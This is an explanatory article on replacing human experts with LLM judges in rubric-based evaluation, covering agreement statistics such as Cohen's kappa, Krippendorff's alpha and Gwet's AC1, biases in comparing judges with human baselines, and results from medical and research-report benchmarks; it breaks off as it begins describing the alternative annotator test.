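# LLM judges in place of human experts in rubric-based evaluation: agreement statistics, unanimity filters and their limits

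## Rubric grading and the argument for replacing experts with LLM judges

Rubric grading assesses open-ended work against a written list of requirements. The list for a given task is its rubric, and each requirement is a criterion. The method comes from education, and AI developers now use it for outputs that have no single correct answer, such as medical advice, legal memos and financial reports. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose as turning implicit judgments of quality into explicit standards that different graders can apply with the same result.

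Evaluators used to pay specialists to grade specialised work against a rubric. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of this grading. An LLM judge is a model prompted to decide whether an output meets a criterion. Some evaluators no longer use human experts for the routine work at all. Whether that is justified depends on what the experts did and on how much a comparison between experts and judges can establish.

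### A worked example

Suppose an investor asks an AI research tool why net profit at Norvane Pigments, an invented company, fell last year and whether it will recover. The tool returns a report. In shortened form it reads: "Net profit fell 38% to $62 million. Titanium ore cost more, and export orders shrank. The margin dropped from 14% to 9%. A new plant should restore earnings by 2028, provided that Europe does not extend its import duties." A rubric for this question might contain four yes/no criteria, and three LLM judges might label the report like this:

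| Criterion: the report... | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives the size of the fall in net profit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| names at least two causes of the fall | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| compares the margin with a competitor's | no | no | no | no |
| identifies a risk that could delay the recovery | yes | no | yes | yes |

The report meets three of the four criteria, so its pass rate is 75%. Each row of the table is one item, meaning one criterion applied to one output. Ten reports on the same question would produce 40 items.

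Judges that label the same items independently form a judge panel. An item is unanimous when they all give it the same label and split otherwise. The item about risk is split here because the proviso about import duties only hints at a risk, and a careful reader could label it either way. The panel's answer is the majority label, the one that more than half of the judges give. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, also offers weighted votes and a rule that requires unanimity.

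The instructions to a judge can be very simple. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial reports, gives the judge the user's question, the report and a criterion, and asks for "Yes" or "No" without an explanation. The paper uses "rubric" to mean a single criterion, so its 14,450 candidate "rubrics" are 14,450 yes/no requirements spread over 104 questions.

### The expert's separate jobs

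"Expert evaluation" covers at least five jobs: writing the criteria, selecting which ones to keep, labelling the items, settling disputes over a label or the wording of a criterion, and, if a model does the labelling, checking its labels against an expert's.

One person can do all of this, but larger projects divide the work. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals took four roles. Two defined the task scope and annotation principles, seven wrote criteria, three audited the medical evidence behind the criteria, and two ruled on disputed criteria.

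In HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote the grading criteria and a single model, GPT-4.1, labels the responses. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares HealthBench with its own Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, while a small set of "consensus" criteria recurs across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used both kinds when it ran HealthBench's grader on Google's AI-written search summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria in that study, 35,028 belonged to a specific conversation, and each criterion went to GPT-4.1 in a separate request.

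HealthBench's criteria carry points, positive for desirable content and negative for errors and safety risks. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the scoring rule:

score = (sum of the points of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive points)

If the four Norvane criteria carried 5, 8, 4 and 3 points, the report would earn 16 of 20, or 80%. If a fifth criterion, "states a figure that the company's accounts contradict", carried −6 points, a report that also met it would drop to 10 of 20, or 50%. A model's overall score on HealthBench is its average score over all conversations, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

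Physicians also checked the grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 labels on 29,511 items, usually with two physicians per item. These items all used 34 consensus criteria that recur across conversations, so the check did not cover the far more numerous criteria written for single conversations.

Later projects gave models more of the work, to varying degrees. JHealthBench-L adapts 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine. Hisada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft the new criteria, and for each one a specialist physician chose a plain translation, the model's draft, a rewrite or deletion. The specialists took the model's proposal for 80.7% of criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. Two other physicians reviewed the result and labelled a sample of responses for checking the automated grader.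 A group centred on the physician co-authors settled the remaining disputes.

*ICBCBench* (2026), another financial research benchmark, used the opposite drafting order. Financial experts wrote the first version of each rubric, GPT-5.4 refined its structure and wording, and at least three more experts reviewed it. A single LLM judge then scored the reports.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) automates both the writing and the selection of rubrics. An LLM drafts several rubrics for a task and keeps the one that best separates a set of sample responses. It then adds criteria for requirements the draft overlooked and removes any that are shallow or off target. Experts' own rubrics are used only afterwards, to assess the finished rubric. FinResearchBench II also uses models to write, filter and apply the criteria, and involves three financial analysts only to check the judges on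 a sample.

### Why evaluators automate

The most common reason for replacing experts with LLMs is cost. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, logged 919 hours of work by 20 clinicians over five months. Each accepted rubric took 17.7 minutes on average and cost about $29.50 at $100 an hour. OpenAI's o3 model wrote one for about $0.02. The gap is real, but the clinicians' time also included reviewing the cases and ranking sample outputs, and their rubrics had to pass a validation test that was not applied to the o3 rubrics. Canvas Medical, which makes the software under evaluation, funded the clinicians' work and employs or contracts four of the paper's nine authors.

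Labelling is the larger burden over time because it must be repeated for every new system. Testing one model on all of HealthBench takes at least 48,562 labels. A physician who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than 400 hours, and a developer who changes a prompt every week cannot wait that long. Labelling took about 500 person-hours for the benchmark in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), where two groups of people labelled every item independently and then rechecked their disagreements.

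Specialists are also scarce. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) valued the time of attorneys from partner law firms at $1,000 an hour, a rate they imputed because much of the work was unpaid. They note that people in the field commonly assume that rubrics are expensive to create because they require experts, but that applying them is easy to automate.

Shah and colleagues draw a moderate conclusion from their figures. They recommend LLM-written rubrics for wide routine coverage and clinician-written rubrics as the baseline, with an LLM scoring both. They consider four arrangements, in which either a clinician or an LLM writes the rubric and either one does the scoring, and they reject only one as inefficient, where a clinician scores against an LLM's criteria.

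Models were first used as graders on simpler tasks. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and asked whether GPT-4 could choose the better of two chatbot answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 85% of votes, excluding ties, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. The study counted its 58 raters as experts, but most were graduate students, and they stated preferences between answers without a rubric. Later studies still follow its practice of using agreement between humans as the standard for judging the model.

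A year later, in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models from three companies, because they worried that a single judge tends to favour outputs from its own model family. Each model scored every answer independently. The scores were combined by vote when answers were marked "correct" or "incorrect", and by averaging when they were rated on a five-point scale. The panel matched human judgments more closely than GPT-4 did on most of their tests, at a seventh to an eighth of the price.

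### The replacement argument

Cheap judges, panels and machine-written criteria make it easy to argue for removing experts from the pipeline. After comparing three LLM judges with three analysts, Luan and colleagues describe LLM evaluation as "sufficiently consistent with human evaluation to replace it for large-scale rubric screening". They limit this conclusion to their own benchmark and say they are not claiming that LLMs can replace experts universally. A general version of the argument needs five premises, some of which usually go unstated.

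1. On a sample of items, LLM judges match experts about as well as experts match each other.
2. Expert labels are the right standard.
3. When all the judges on a panel agree on an item, their label is the one experts would give.
4. Criteria that pass automatic filters keep that property and are worth asking.
5. Experts contributed nothing else that the evaluation loses when they leave.

If all five are true, a panel of LLM judges can run the evaluation and the results will be as good as before.

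Studies usually test Premise 1. It doesn't require perfect agreement, because two physicians who read the same response often label it differently, and then no judge could match both. It requires only that agreement stay roughly the same when a judge replaces one of the physicians, which is about what OpenAI reported for HealthBench's grader.

The argument needs premise 2 because agreement with experts matters only if their labels capture the quality the evaluation is meant to measure. An analyst might label the Norvane report carefully and still be wrong about whether a hint at import duties counts as a risk.

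Premise 3 concerns single items, whereas premise 1 concerns an average over many. For example, all three judges answered "no" when asked whether the Norvane report contains a comparison with a competitor. Under premise 3, an evaluator can record that "no" as the analysts' answer without asking an analyst.

Premise 4 extends this to criteria that no expert has seen. A filter might discard every criterion on which the judges split for even one report, along with every criterion that all reports pass or all reports fail. Some pipelines call the remaining criteria "gold". The premise is that the judges' unanimous labels on these criteria are still the labels experts would give, and that the criteria concern something an investor would care about. The second part is needed because a criterion can be easy to judge consistently and separate one report from another while having little to do with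 whether the report is good.

Premise 5 covers everything experts do besides labelling. An analyst reading the Norvane report might notice that the rubric has no criterion for one-off write-downs, and add one. The premise holds only if models can do this work equally well or the evaluation can work without it.

Only the claim that LLM judges can replace experts entirely requires all five premises. HealthBench keeps its physicians' criteria and uses a single judge, so it needs only premises 1 and 2. An evaluator who trusts labels because a panel is unanimous also needs premise 3, and one who lets the panel choose the criteria needs premise 4 as well.

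## Agreement statistics: what each one counts

Premise 1 is that LLM judges agree with experts about as much as experts agree with each other. Testing it requires measuring both kinds of agreement, and both results depend on which statistic the evaluator picks. The same labels can give 0.90 on one statistic and 0.59 on another because the statistics count different things.

### The counts behind the statistics

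Suppose a financial analyst and an LLM judge label the same 1,000 items, which come from 250 reports like the one on Norvane Pigments, with four criteria each. The analyst labels 900 items "met" and 100 "not met". The judge gives the analyst's label on 90% of the items in each group. If the analyst is always right, the judge is right 90% of the time on both labels. A two-by-two table, known as a confusion matrix, holds the whole result:

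| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst: met | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Analyst: not met | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of items to which the judge and the expert give the same label, here (810 + 90) ÷ 1,000, or 90%. It is easy to interpret, but a judge that labelled every item "met" without reading the reports would also reach 90%.

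The table also shows that the analyst agreed with only 90 of the judge's 180 "not met" labels. If a developer used those labels to look for faults in the reports, half would be false alarms.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for label frequencies. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach if they labelled independently of each other but kept using each label as often as they do now:

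kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The analyst marks 90% of items "met" and the judge marks 82%. If their verdicts were statistically independent, both would mark "met" on 0.90 × 0.82 = 73.8% of items and "not met" on 0.10 × 0.18 = 1.8%, so expected agreement is 75.6%. Observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.756) ÷ (1 − 0.756), or 0.59. For the judge that always marks "met", expected and observed agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0.

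Kappa changes with the mix of labels even when the judge's accuracy doesn't. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives a general equation for this. If the expert is always right, the judge is right with probability *a* on both labels, and a share *p* of the items is "met", the equation reduces to:

kappa = (2a − 1) × p(1 − p) ÷ [(2a − 1) × p(1 − p) + (1 − a) ÷ 2]

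With *a* at 0.9, kappa is 0.80 when half the items are "met", 0.74 when 77% are and 0.59 when 90% are.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of rater pairs that give an item different labels. Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from all items and raters would differ. For yes/no labels it equals 2p(1 − p) × n ÷ (n − 1), where *p* is the share of "met" among all *n* labels. Alpha works with any number of raters and allows missing labels, but it only counts items that at least two raters labelled. On a five-point scale, it can also treat a three-point difference as worse than a one-point difference. With two raters and yes/no labels, alpha is usually close to kappa, and here it is 0.58.

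Macro F1 and balanced accuracy give both labels equal weight, even when one is rarer. The F1 score for a label is twice the number of items on which both raters used it, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. That is 1,620 ÷ 1,720 = 0.94 for "met" and 180 ÷ 280 = 0.64 for "not met", and macro F1 is their average, 0.79. Balanced accuracy averages the share of the expert's "met" labels that the judge reproduces and the share of the expert's "not met" labels that it reproduces. Both shares are 90% here, so balanced accuracy is 0.90. For the judge that labels every item "met", the shares are 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as a coin flip.

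Correlations measure whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, Spearman's uses their ranks, and Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs of items that both raters put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. The three can differ on a ten-point scale, but Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show that on yes/no labels they all equal the phi coefficient, provided that both raters use both labels. Reporting all three for such labels therefore gives no more information than reporting one. Rao and Callison-Burch also show that kappa is never larger than phi in absolute value, and that the two are equal only when both raters say "met" equally often. In the example, phi is 0.62 and kappa is lower, at 0.59, because the judge says "met" less often than the analyst.

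On graded scores the difference can be much larger, since a judge that always scores lower than the experts can still correlate with them almost perfectly. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Judge's Verdict* with a hypothetical judge that scores answers 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. They then tested 54 models on 1,994 answers scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Thirty-six of the models correlated at 0.80 or better with the average of three annotators, but only 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa.

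### Is kappa's dependence on label frequencies a fault?

Gwet gives an example in which two raters classify 125 people. Both say "positive" for 118 and they disagree on the other seven, so agreement is 94.4%. But Scott's pi, a statistic closely related to kappa, is −0.03, which would mean that they agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

Gwet blames the expected-agreement term, which treats every label as a possible guess. In practice, raters are certain about most cases and guess only on some. Gwet assumes that guesses produce agreement half the time and estimates the share of cases that involve a guess as 4p(1 − p), where *p* is now the average of the two raters' "met" rates. This gives the coefficient AC1:

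AC1 = (observed agreement − 2p(1 − p)) ÷ (1 − 2p(1 − p))

*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* makes the related complaint that kappa gives two raters no credit for their expertise when they label most cases positive because they correctly recognise that most are positive.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that 2p(1 − p) is the rate at which two independent raters would *disagree*. As labels become more lopsided, chance agreement becomes more likely, yet AC1 goes up. Their example is two raters who each say "positive" 90% of the time. They must agree on at least 80% of cases, because every disagreement requires one of them to say "negative", and each does so only 10% of the time. At that minimum, AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

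Applying each statistic to the judge from the worked example, and to the judge that always says "met", shows what is at stake for rubric grading:

| Statistic | Right 90% of the time, half "met" | Right 90% of the time, 77% "met" | Right 90% of the time, 90% "met" | Always says "met", 90% "met" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
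| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.58 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Phi | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.62 | undefined |
| Macro F1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

AC1 ranks the judge that never reads the reports above the one that catches nine failures in ten. That is a serious defect in a statistic for choosing judges, because a rubric is largely meant to find the requirements an output misses. Kappa's fall from 0.80 to 0.59 also reflects a real loss in the reliability of the judge's "not met" labels. The share of those labels that are wrong rises from one in ten when half the items are "met" to one in two when 90% are.

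Kappa is much less useful for comparing judges that were tested on different material. A judge with a kappa of 0.59 on mostly good reports may be just as accurate as one with 0.80 on mixed reports. Balanced accuracy is better here because it depends only on the judge's hit rates for the two labels. But it requires treating one rater's labels as the truth, and it is unstable when one label is very rare. If a sample has only ten "not met" items, a single mistake on one of them lowers balanced accuracy by five points.

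When nearly every item gets the same label, chance-corrected figures carry almost no information. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six LLM judges whether a chatbot had refused to answer, using 300 responses, each in English and five translations. Two of the judges agreed with themselves across languages 99.89% of the time but had an alpha of 0.00. One stray "yes" among a judge's 1,800 labels would produce both figures. The sample had almost no refusals, so it couldn't show whether the judges would recognise one, and the alpha of zero doesn't mean they were guessing. A third judge gave the same label every time, which left its alpha undefined. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report percent agreement and alpha together for this reason, but testing whether a judge recognises the rare label requires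 more items that have it.

The verbal scale that often accompanies kappa adds little. It comes from Landis and Koch, who called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". They acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. The judge in the table drops from "substantial" to "moderate" even though its error rate doesn't rise. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the scale to AC1, since AC1 is usually higher than kappa for the same labels.

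### Three raters and the unanimous share

Studies of judge panels sometimes report how often all the judges agree, and sometimes how often two judges agree on average. For three raters and yes/no labels, either figure gives the other. Three raters form three pairs. If all three give the same label, all three pairs agree. If they split, the split must be two against one, so exactly one pair agrees. When *U* is the share of unanimous items:

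mean pairwise agreement = U + (1 − U) ÷ 3

The three judges of the Norvane report were unanimous on three of four items, so *U* is 0.75 and mean pairwise agreement is 0.75 + 0.25 ÷ 3, or 83%. Counting the pairs directly gives the same answer, since judges A and C agree on all four items and each agrees with B on three. With eight "yes" labels and four "no" labels, alpha is 0.66, but four items are far too few to make it reliable.

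The same rule converts pairwise agreement into unanimity. A panel with 90% pairwise agreement must be unanimous on 85% of items, and one with 80% must be unanimous on 70%. One study's pairwise agreement shouldn't be compared directly with another's unanimity rate, because a panel's pairwise agreement is always higher than its unanimity rate unless it never splits. Pairwise agreement can't fall below one third, even if the panel splits on every item.

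Label frequencies affect unanimity. Three raters who each said "met" at random 90% of the time would be unanimous on 73% of items. With only two labels, at least two of the three raters must agree on every item, but if raters can also answer "cannot assess", all three may give different labels.

### Matching the reference

To test premise 1, an evaluator has to compare the judge and the humans with the same kind of reference. Many studies instead measure the judge's agreement with the average or majority rating of several humans, then compare it with the agreement between two individual humans. This favours the judge, because combining the ratings removes some of the individual humans' errors from the reference.

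For scores, suppose every pair of raters correlates at *r* and their scores have the same spread. Another rater of equal quality will then correlate with the average of *k* raters at:

r × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r))

If two humans' scores correlate at 0.5, a judge that is only as good as one human correlates at about 0.61 with the average of three humans. Comparing 0.61 with 0.5 therefore makes the judge look better than a human when it is only equally good.

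The same thing happens with yes/no labels. If three experts and a judge are each right on 90% of items and make their errors independently, any two experts agree on 82% of items. The experts' majority label is right 97% of the time, so the judge agrees with it on 88%. Reporting these two agreement rates side by side would make the judge look better than the experts, although all four raters are equally accurate.

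The opposite mistake is to compare each expert with a majority that includes that expert's own vote. In this example, the experts would then score 91% and seem better than the judge.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In one of its three datasets, nine computer science students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code from 1 to 5. The students' alpha with each other was 0.23. The model Mistral Large scored 0.28 against their median rating, so it appeared to beat them. But when the paper compared each student with the median of the other eight, the students scored 0.40. The model no longer appeared to be ahead, although the students' lead of 0.12 was not statistically significant with only 124 pieces of code.

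Newer models did no better on this dataset. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.17 and 0.19 against the same baseline of 0.40, and for these models the gaps were significant. The scores are based on overall ratings of code, so they are weak evidence of how well the models would apply specific criteria.

Holding out a human still leaves the comparison slightly unequal. With nine raters, the judge is compared with the median of nine and each human with the median of eight, which makes little difference. With three raters, the difference matters more. In the correlation example, a held-out human would reach only 0.58 against the average of the other two, while the equally good judge reaches 0.61 against the average of all three. With yes/no labels, the two remaining experts can also tie. Comparing individuals avoids both problems. The evaluator averages the judge's agreement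 with each expert and compares it with the average agreement between pairs of experts. On the readability data, that gives 0.11 for the model and 0.18 for the students.

A subtler bias appears when evaluators look only at items on which humans disagree. This selection lowers the humans' measured agreement but does not depend on the judge's ratings. He et al. found that GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat humans by 0.43 when rating the content of disputed code summaries. They then put a human in the judge's place and used the other two raters to decide which summaries were disputed. That human "beat" the other two by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python code, while GPT-4-turbo's lead under the same procedure was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. GPT-4-turbo's apparent advantage was therefore not evidence that it judged better than people.

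### Items, total scores and rankings

A rubric produces results at several levels, and evaluators care about different ones. A doctor who wants to know whether an answer omits a drug interaction needs the right label on one item. A developer may only need to know which of two systems is better. Agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at another.

Errors on individual items can cancel out in the total. The panel's majority labels for the Norvane report were yes, yes, no and yes. A judge that answered no, yes, yes and yes would give the report the same pass rate, 75%, while disagreeing with the panel on half the items. It would have missed the size of the fall in profit, which the report gives, and credited the report with a comparison it doesn't contain.

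Pooling items from different criteria can hide poor agreement on some of the criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a rubric with one easy criterion that 80% of outputs meet, on which kappa is 0.9, and one hard criterion that 5% meet, on which kappa is 0.2. Pooling the items gives a kappa of about 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55.

Pooling criteria can inflate kappa. Suppose an even simpler judge always answers "met" for the easy criterion and "not met" for the hard one, without reading anything. Its kappa is 0 on each criterion, but if both have the same number of items, its pooled kappa is 0.75, because its answers reflect which criterion is usually met. Rubrics tend to mix easy and hard criteria, so a respectable pooled kappa may show only that a judge can tell the easy criteria from the hard ones.

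Pooling across tasks has a similar effect. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items from six benchmarks. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is lower when a judge scores consistently too high or too low, or ranks the answers differently. On a scale from 0 to 5, the correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 over all the items but only 0.517 on the 25 items from MT-Bench. Both figures are for the six models averaged together. For individual models, the correlation with the average human score was between 0.60 and 0.82.

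The average gap between the models' scores and the humans' was smaller on MT-Bench (8.5% of the scale) than on a sentence-similarity benchmark (10.2%), even though the intraclass correlation was low on MT-Bench and 0.905 on the other benchmark. This correlation depends on how much the items differ from each other, so a small error lowers the coefficient more when most answers are of similar quality. The average gap may be the better guide to whether a score is roughly right, but a low coefficient is a concern for an evaluator who needs to pick the best of several similar answers.

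Rankings of systems can survive many errors on items, provided the judge makes them at the same rate for every system. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive how much a judge shrinks the difference between two systems:

measured difference = true difference × (hit rate on "met" + hit rate on "not met" − 1)

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For the judge in the worked example, it is 0.8. If one research tool actually meets 90% of criteria and another meets 80%, the judge will score them at 82% and 74%. It understates both tools and narrows the gap from ten points to eight, but ranks them correctly.

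Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking systems in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for macro F1 and 67.5% for percent agreement. The simulation assumed that each judge's error rates were the same for every system, the assumption most likely to fail in practice.

Suppose the judge is lenient towards the weaker tool, perhaps because the tool's style is similar to its own. It correctly labels 95% of the criteria that the tool meets, but only half of those that the tool misses. The judge's scores are now 86% for the weaker tool and 82% for the stronger one. Its labels are right on 86% of items for the weaker tool and 90% for the stronger one, so its average item agreement looks good even though its ranking is wrong. An evaluator can detect this only by calculating the hit rates separately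 for each tool.

A weakness of ranking agreement is that there are rarely many systems to rank. Five systems form ten pairs, so Kendall's tau is 0.8 if the judge and the experts order one pair differently, and 0.6 if they order two differently. The correlation is computed from only five points, even if each system's score is based on thousands of labels.

### What an agreement figure must state

Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 recent papers on LLM judges and found that authors rarely explain how they handled ties, invalid outputs and refusals to judge. Of the eleven recommendations in their checklist, the most useful for yes/no labels are to report percent agreement together with kappa, to report no more than one correlation, to state the level of aggregation and to print the confusion matrix. The matrix matters because a strict judge and a lenient one can have the same percent agreement,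 kappa and phi, which don't change if the numbers of false positives and false negatives are swapped.

To interpret an agreement figure, a reader needs to know, among other things, who the raters were and how their labels were combined, since a single expert, a majority and an average are different references. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, two of the paper's authors provided the human labels, which agreed with the judge's on 89.3% of items, with a kappa of 0.76. These figures are better evidence of how well the judge's labels match the authors' intentions than of how outside experts would label the same items.

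Evaluators should also report how many items they used, how they chose them, and how many outputs and criteria the items came from. The 664 items in that study came from 100 model responses. One misreading of a response can affect several criteria, so the items don't amount to 664 independent tests.

Excluding items can change a result more than switching judges does. *MindTailor* (2026), which tests a system for emotional support, had LLM judges say which of two replies was better or declare a tie. Two of the judges agreed on 66% of all comparisons, and on 82% of those that neither had called a tie. A similar problem arises when judges may answer "cannot assess". An evaluator can drop those items, count them as "not met" or treat them as a third label, and the resulting statistic measures something different in each case. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that a kappa of 0.7 after dropping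 5% of items isn't comparable with 0.7 after dropping 40%. Keeping only items on which both a human panel and a judge panel were unanimous is an even stronger exclusion.

Papers should report label frequencies separately for each rater. When they don't, readers can sometimes estimate the frequencies from agreement and kappa. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* reports 89.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.76, which imply an expected agreement of about 55%. If both raters used each label at the same rate, roughly two thirds of the items received the more common label, so the high agreement didn't come from an extremely lopsided sample.

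Finally, an agreement statistic needs a confidence interval. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of scientific conversations, checked its judges on 80 cases and found 71.2% agreement on one yes/no measure. With that sample size, the 95% interval extends about ten points in each direction. When several items come from the same output, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a cluster bootstrap. The evaluator draws whole outputs at random with replacement, recalculates the statistic, repeats this many times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of results. Resampling individual items instead would usually make the interval too narrow.

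A few sentences are enough to report the worked example. One analyst and one LLM judge labelled 1,000 items from 250 reports, with no exclusions. The analyst labelled 90% of items "met" and the judge 82%. They agreed on 90% of items, with a 95% interval of about 88% to 92% if errors don't cluster within reports, and kappa was 0.59. Including the four counts (810, 90, 10 and 90) would let a reader calculate every other statistic in the comparison table.

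## How closely LLM judges match experts when both apply a rubric

Agreement between LLM judges and people varies by field, and it is close on some kinds of criteria and poor on others. In an early study from 2024, Szymanski and colleagues found that experts agreed with LLM judges only 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Those judges are now several generations old, and the experts were choosing between whole answers, so the figures are weak evidence about how current judges apply a single criterion. Newer studies give people and models the same criteria and compare their labels.

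### Health answers and research reports

In 2025, OpenAI reported how well GPT-4.1's labels matched physicians' labels on the 34 consensus criteria in HealthBench, a large medical benchmark. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709, compared with about 0.5 at best for random guessing. Individual physicians scored in about the same range as GPT-4.1, which supports premise 1 for the consensus criteria. The comparison did not cover the criteria written for single conversations, so it does not support premise 1 for them.

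Agreement was higher in *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that checks how much relevant knowledge a research report covers. Ten PhD-level annotators labelled 3,695 items from 12 reports, each from a different field. Two annotators labelled each item independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a macro F1 of 0.893 against the final labels, compared with 0.865 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.840 for Qwen 3.8 Max.

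The criteria help explain the difference. A typical one requires a report on the history of "roguelike" video games to state that the 1980 game Rogue was the forerunner of the genre and gave it its name. A grader only has to find that statement or a clear paraphrase, whereas a physician who labels a health answer often has to decide whether the answer handles a point well.

Still, 0.893 isn't enough to decide premise 1 without the score a single annotator would get against the same settled labels. The items are also clustered by report, with about 300 from each.

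Huang and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark's scores ranked reports as experts would. Three experts rated 72 reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. Within each research question, the benchmark's scores and the experts' average ratings had a Kendall's tau of 0.70 to 0.75. With six reports per question, the two rankings typically disagreed on about two of the 15 pairs. That is good enough to separate strong reports from weak ones, but not to choose reliably between two close competitors on a single question.

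### Research plans

LLM judges did much worse on research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write plans for machine-learning projects. They asked 25 experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare its plans with those it wrote before training. Three experts compared the two plans for each of 100 research goals, with 45 minutes per goal. Each expert chose the better plan and then labelled both against ten criteria, which gives about 2,000 items.

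GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did the same tasks. The table compares each model and the models' majority with the experts' majority. The last three columns cover only the trained model's plans.

| Judge | Same preferred plan | Kappa for preference | Same label on criteria | Experts' "met" labels reproduced | Experts' "not met" labels reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.3% | 0.44 | 39.7% | 29.3% | 95.0% |
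| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 | 52.6% | 45.5% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 | 44.0% | 34.1% | 96.2% |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 | 45.0% | 34.9% | 96.8% |

The panel's overall preference matched the experts' on 69.2% of goals, with a margin of error of about nine points. GPT-5 alone scored higher than the panel, but the sample is too small to be sure it was the better judge. Claude's preferences were almost unrelated to the experts'.

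The experts often disagreed with each other too. All three preferred the same plan on only 33 goals, and on 31 of those they chose the trained model's. The trained model won 70% of all the experts' assessments. If three experts had each favoured it independently at that rate, they would have been unanimous on about 37 goals. Tied scores may have lowered the actual count, so the experts probably agreed more than this comparison suggests. Even so, their majority preference is an unreliable standard, and a judge's failure to match it is only weak evidence of poor judgment.

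The result is clearer for the criteria. The figures in the table imply that the experts' majority marked about 84% of the trained model's items "met", while the judge panel's majority marked about 30%. A grader that marked every item "met" without reading the plans would have agreed with the experts on about 84% of items, nearly twice the panel's rate. On the untrained model's plans, the panel agreed with the experts on 46.1% of items. Kappa was 0.14 for the trained model's plans and 0.16 for the untrained model's.

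Premise 1 fails here even without a direct figure for agreement between experts. An average expert marked 80% of the trained model's items and 74% of the untrained model's items as "met". Two experts labelling at random at those rates would agree on about 68% and 61% of items, respectively. Real experts probably agree at least that often, and the judges agreed with experts much less often.

### How a replacement test works

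If an LLM judge's agreement figure is slightly below the experts', an evaluator still has to decide whether the gap is small enough to ignore and whether the sample is large enough to show it. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a procedure, the alt-test, that turns this into a yes/no decision. The test needs at least three human annotators and between 50 and 100 items.

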